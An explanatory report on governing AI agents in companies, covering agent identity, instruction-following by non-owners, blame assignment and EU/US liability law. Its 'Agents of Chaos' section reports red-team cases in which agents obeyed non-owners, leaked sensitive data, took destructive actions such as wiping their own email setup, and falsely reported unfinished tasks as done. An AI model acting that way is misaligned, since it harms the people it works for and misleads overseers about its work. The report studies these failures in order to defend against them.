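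Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any other agent in an open environment may be hostile. A company can then restrict its own agent to a few harmless actions or join voluntary schemes in which agents prove who they represent. These schemes are still mostly plans. Websites can get free identity certificates from Let's Encrypt, but agents have no widely trusted equivalent. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people. One person who runs a hundred agents can have them all recommend one another.

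A company can also leave the first setting without noticing. If customers start using their own agents to send changes of address, the company's sub-agent is dealing with agents that the company doesn't govern. The framework is useful for spotting such cases, but Reid and colleagues don't measure how much each of the possible controls they describe reduces harm, and much of their evidence about strangers' agents comes from simulations.

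### Whose instructions do agents follow?

Permissions limit an agent's actions but not who can persuade it to take them. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six agents that ran continuously for two weeks in February 2026. Each had a virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account and access to a chat server. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two Claude Opus 4.6.

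Every agent had an owner, the person who set it up and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers, many of whom did not own the agents and had no authority over them, wrote to the agents and tried to make them misbehave. In the eleven cases the study describes, agents followed instructions from non-owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. Some accepted a false identity as real, and some passed unsafe habits to other agents. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

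In one case, a non-owner asked an agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email. After the non-owner twice approved a drastic alternative, the agent reset its email setup and lost access to its own mail. Asking for confirmation didn't help, because the agent asked the non-owner instead of its owner.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure, so their results don't show how often agents fail. Their setup was also unusually permissive. The agents could run any command and rewrite their own instructions, and the researchers didn't follow the software's advice to keep untrusted people off the agents' chat channels. Newer models may be harder to mislead.

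But a customer service agent has to read messages from people who have no authority over it, so a company can't just block those messages. The company can instead have the database check authority, rather than the agent. The sub-agent could then change an address only on the account registered to the email address that the request came from, whatever instructions the message contained. That rule would also have protected the second Anna Schmidt.

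In one example from the study, an instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to set up correctly, because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered.

### Does a job title shift the blame?

Naming a responsible person helps only if that person feels responsible. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, researchers from Boston University and the consultancy BCG, ran an experiment on this question in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), which PYMNTS covered in *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026). They surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance and found that 23% worked at organisations that list AI agents on their organisational or workflow charts.

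The managers then all reviewed the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors. Some were told that an AI tool had produced them, others that an "AI employee" had, and the rest that a human employee had.

Across all the managers, the label made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome, but it did among those whose organisations already put agents on their charts. These managers caught roughly 37% of errors under the "AI employee" label, compared with 44% under the "tool" label. The share who asked for further review was 22 percentage points higher, at nearly three-quarters. They also assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

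These results come from a subgroup of at most about 290 managers, divided among three labels. Organisations that put agents on their charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so something other than the chart may make their managers sensitive to the label. Still, the finding matters for delegation chains, because if a manager passes a doubtful document to another reviewer who also treats it as the AI's work, the extra review may catch little.

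Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that "some human person has to be responsible for that process". The study recommends pairing each agent with a responsible person and setting standards so that reviewers do their own review instead of requesting a second one. Calling agents employees didn't produce the increase in adoption that companies hope for in the experiment, according to MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy.

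### Who is legally responsible?

In both the EU and the US, a legal claim over an agent's actions is made against a person or company behind it. In the EU, the second Anna Schmidt would probably rely on Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. The claim would normally be against the company that decides why and how to use the data. A software supplier that processes data for the company is liable only if it breaks its own duties under the regulation or departs from the company's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

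The agent's maker may also be liable under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. But only individuals can claim, and the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost or corrupted private data, not purely financial loss, so it would rarely apply to mistakes in office work. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it in 2025.

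A German case shows how a court may treat an automated mistake. In 2024 the regional court in Kiel (case 6 O 151/23) ruled against a business information service whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the commercial register for having no assets. The court held the service responsible because it had chosen to use the software, even though no employee had made the error.

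The US has no general federal law on liability for agents, so most claims depend on state law and ordinary contract and negligence rules. Nearly every state has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Section 14 allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. The federal E-Sign Act also requires the agent's action to be legally attributable to the person it would bind. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from escaping liability by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously.

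Suppliers may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when employers used it. In July 2024 a federal court in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of a company that acts for another. The ruling didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated.

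None of these laws has a specific rule for an agent that another agent created. This hardly matters for the address change, since the company started the chain and owns the database. It could matter more if a lead agent writes and installs a new agent that injures someone. The EU directive makes whoever substantially modifies a product liable as its manufacturer, but it doesn't specify whether a company substantially modifies a product when its agent builds another agent. In the US, a court might have to decide whether a contract binds a company if a sub-agent exceeded limits the other side couldn't see.

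Responsibility is even harder to assign when agents from many companies contribute to a harm. If each acted reasonably and no single step was decisive, the victim may have nobody to sue. Reid and colleagues leave this gap to lawmakers. Contracts can settle some of these questions in advance, but only between companies that know they are dealing with each other.

### Do these controls slow deployment?

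Controls add work to each rollout, but a rollout can stall without them. Reid and colleagues report that many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors won't approve a system whose possible actions they can't list. Companies usually respond by restricting the agent until the assessors can list them. Narrow permissions therefore often help an agent get approved, but they limit it to routine procedures.

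In the hypothetical rollout, narrowing permissions took an extra 1.4 weeks, and the company also spent four weeks waiting for decisions. If a clear list of permissions cut that wait to two weeks, the company would finish sooner despite the extra work. If the security officer took just as long to decide, the rollout would be slower but safer.

No published study compares rollouts with and without these controls, so whether they speed up or slow down deployment is a matter of judgement. They probably speed it up for agents that can move money, change customer records or deal with strangers, because cautious companies would otherwise refuse to use such agents. For an agent that drafts documents a person will read anyway, requiring a separate identity, a sponsor and an expiry date for every sub-agent may only add delay.

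Companies can also introduce permissions in stages. A customer service department could let its sub-agents change addresses while the risk team is still deciding whether to let them issue refunds.
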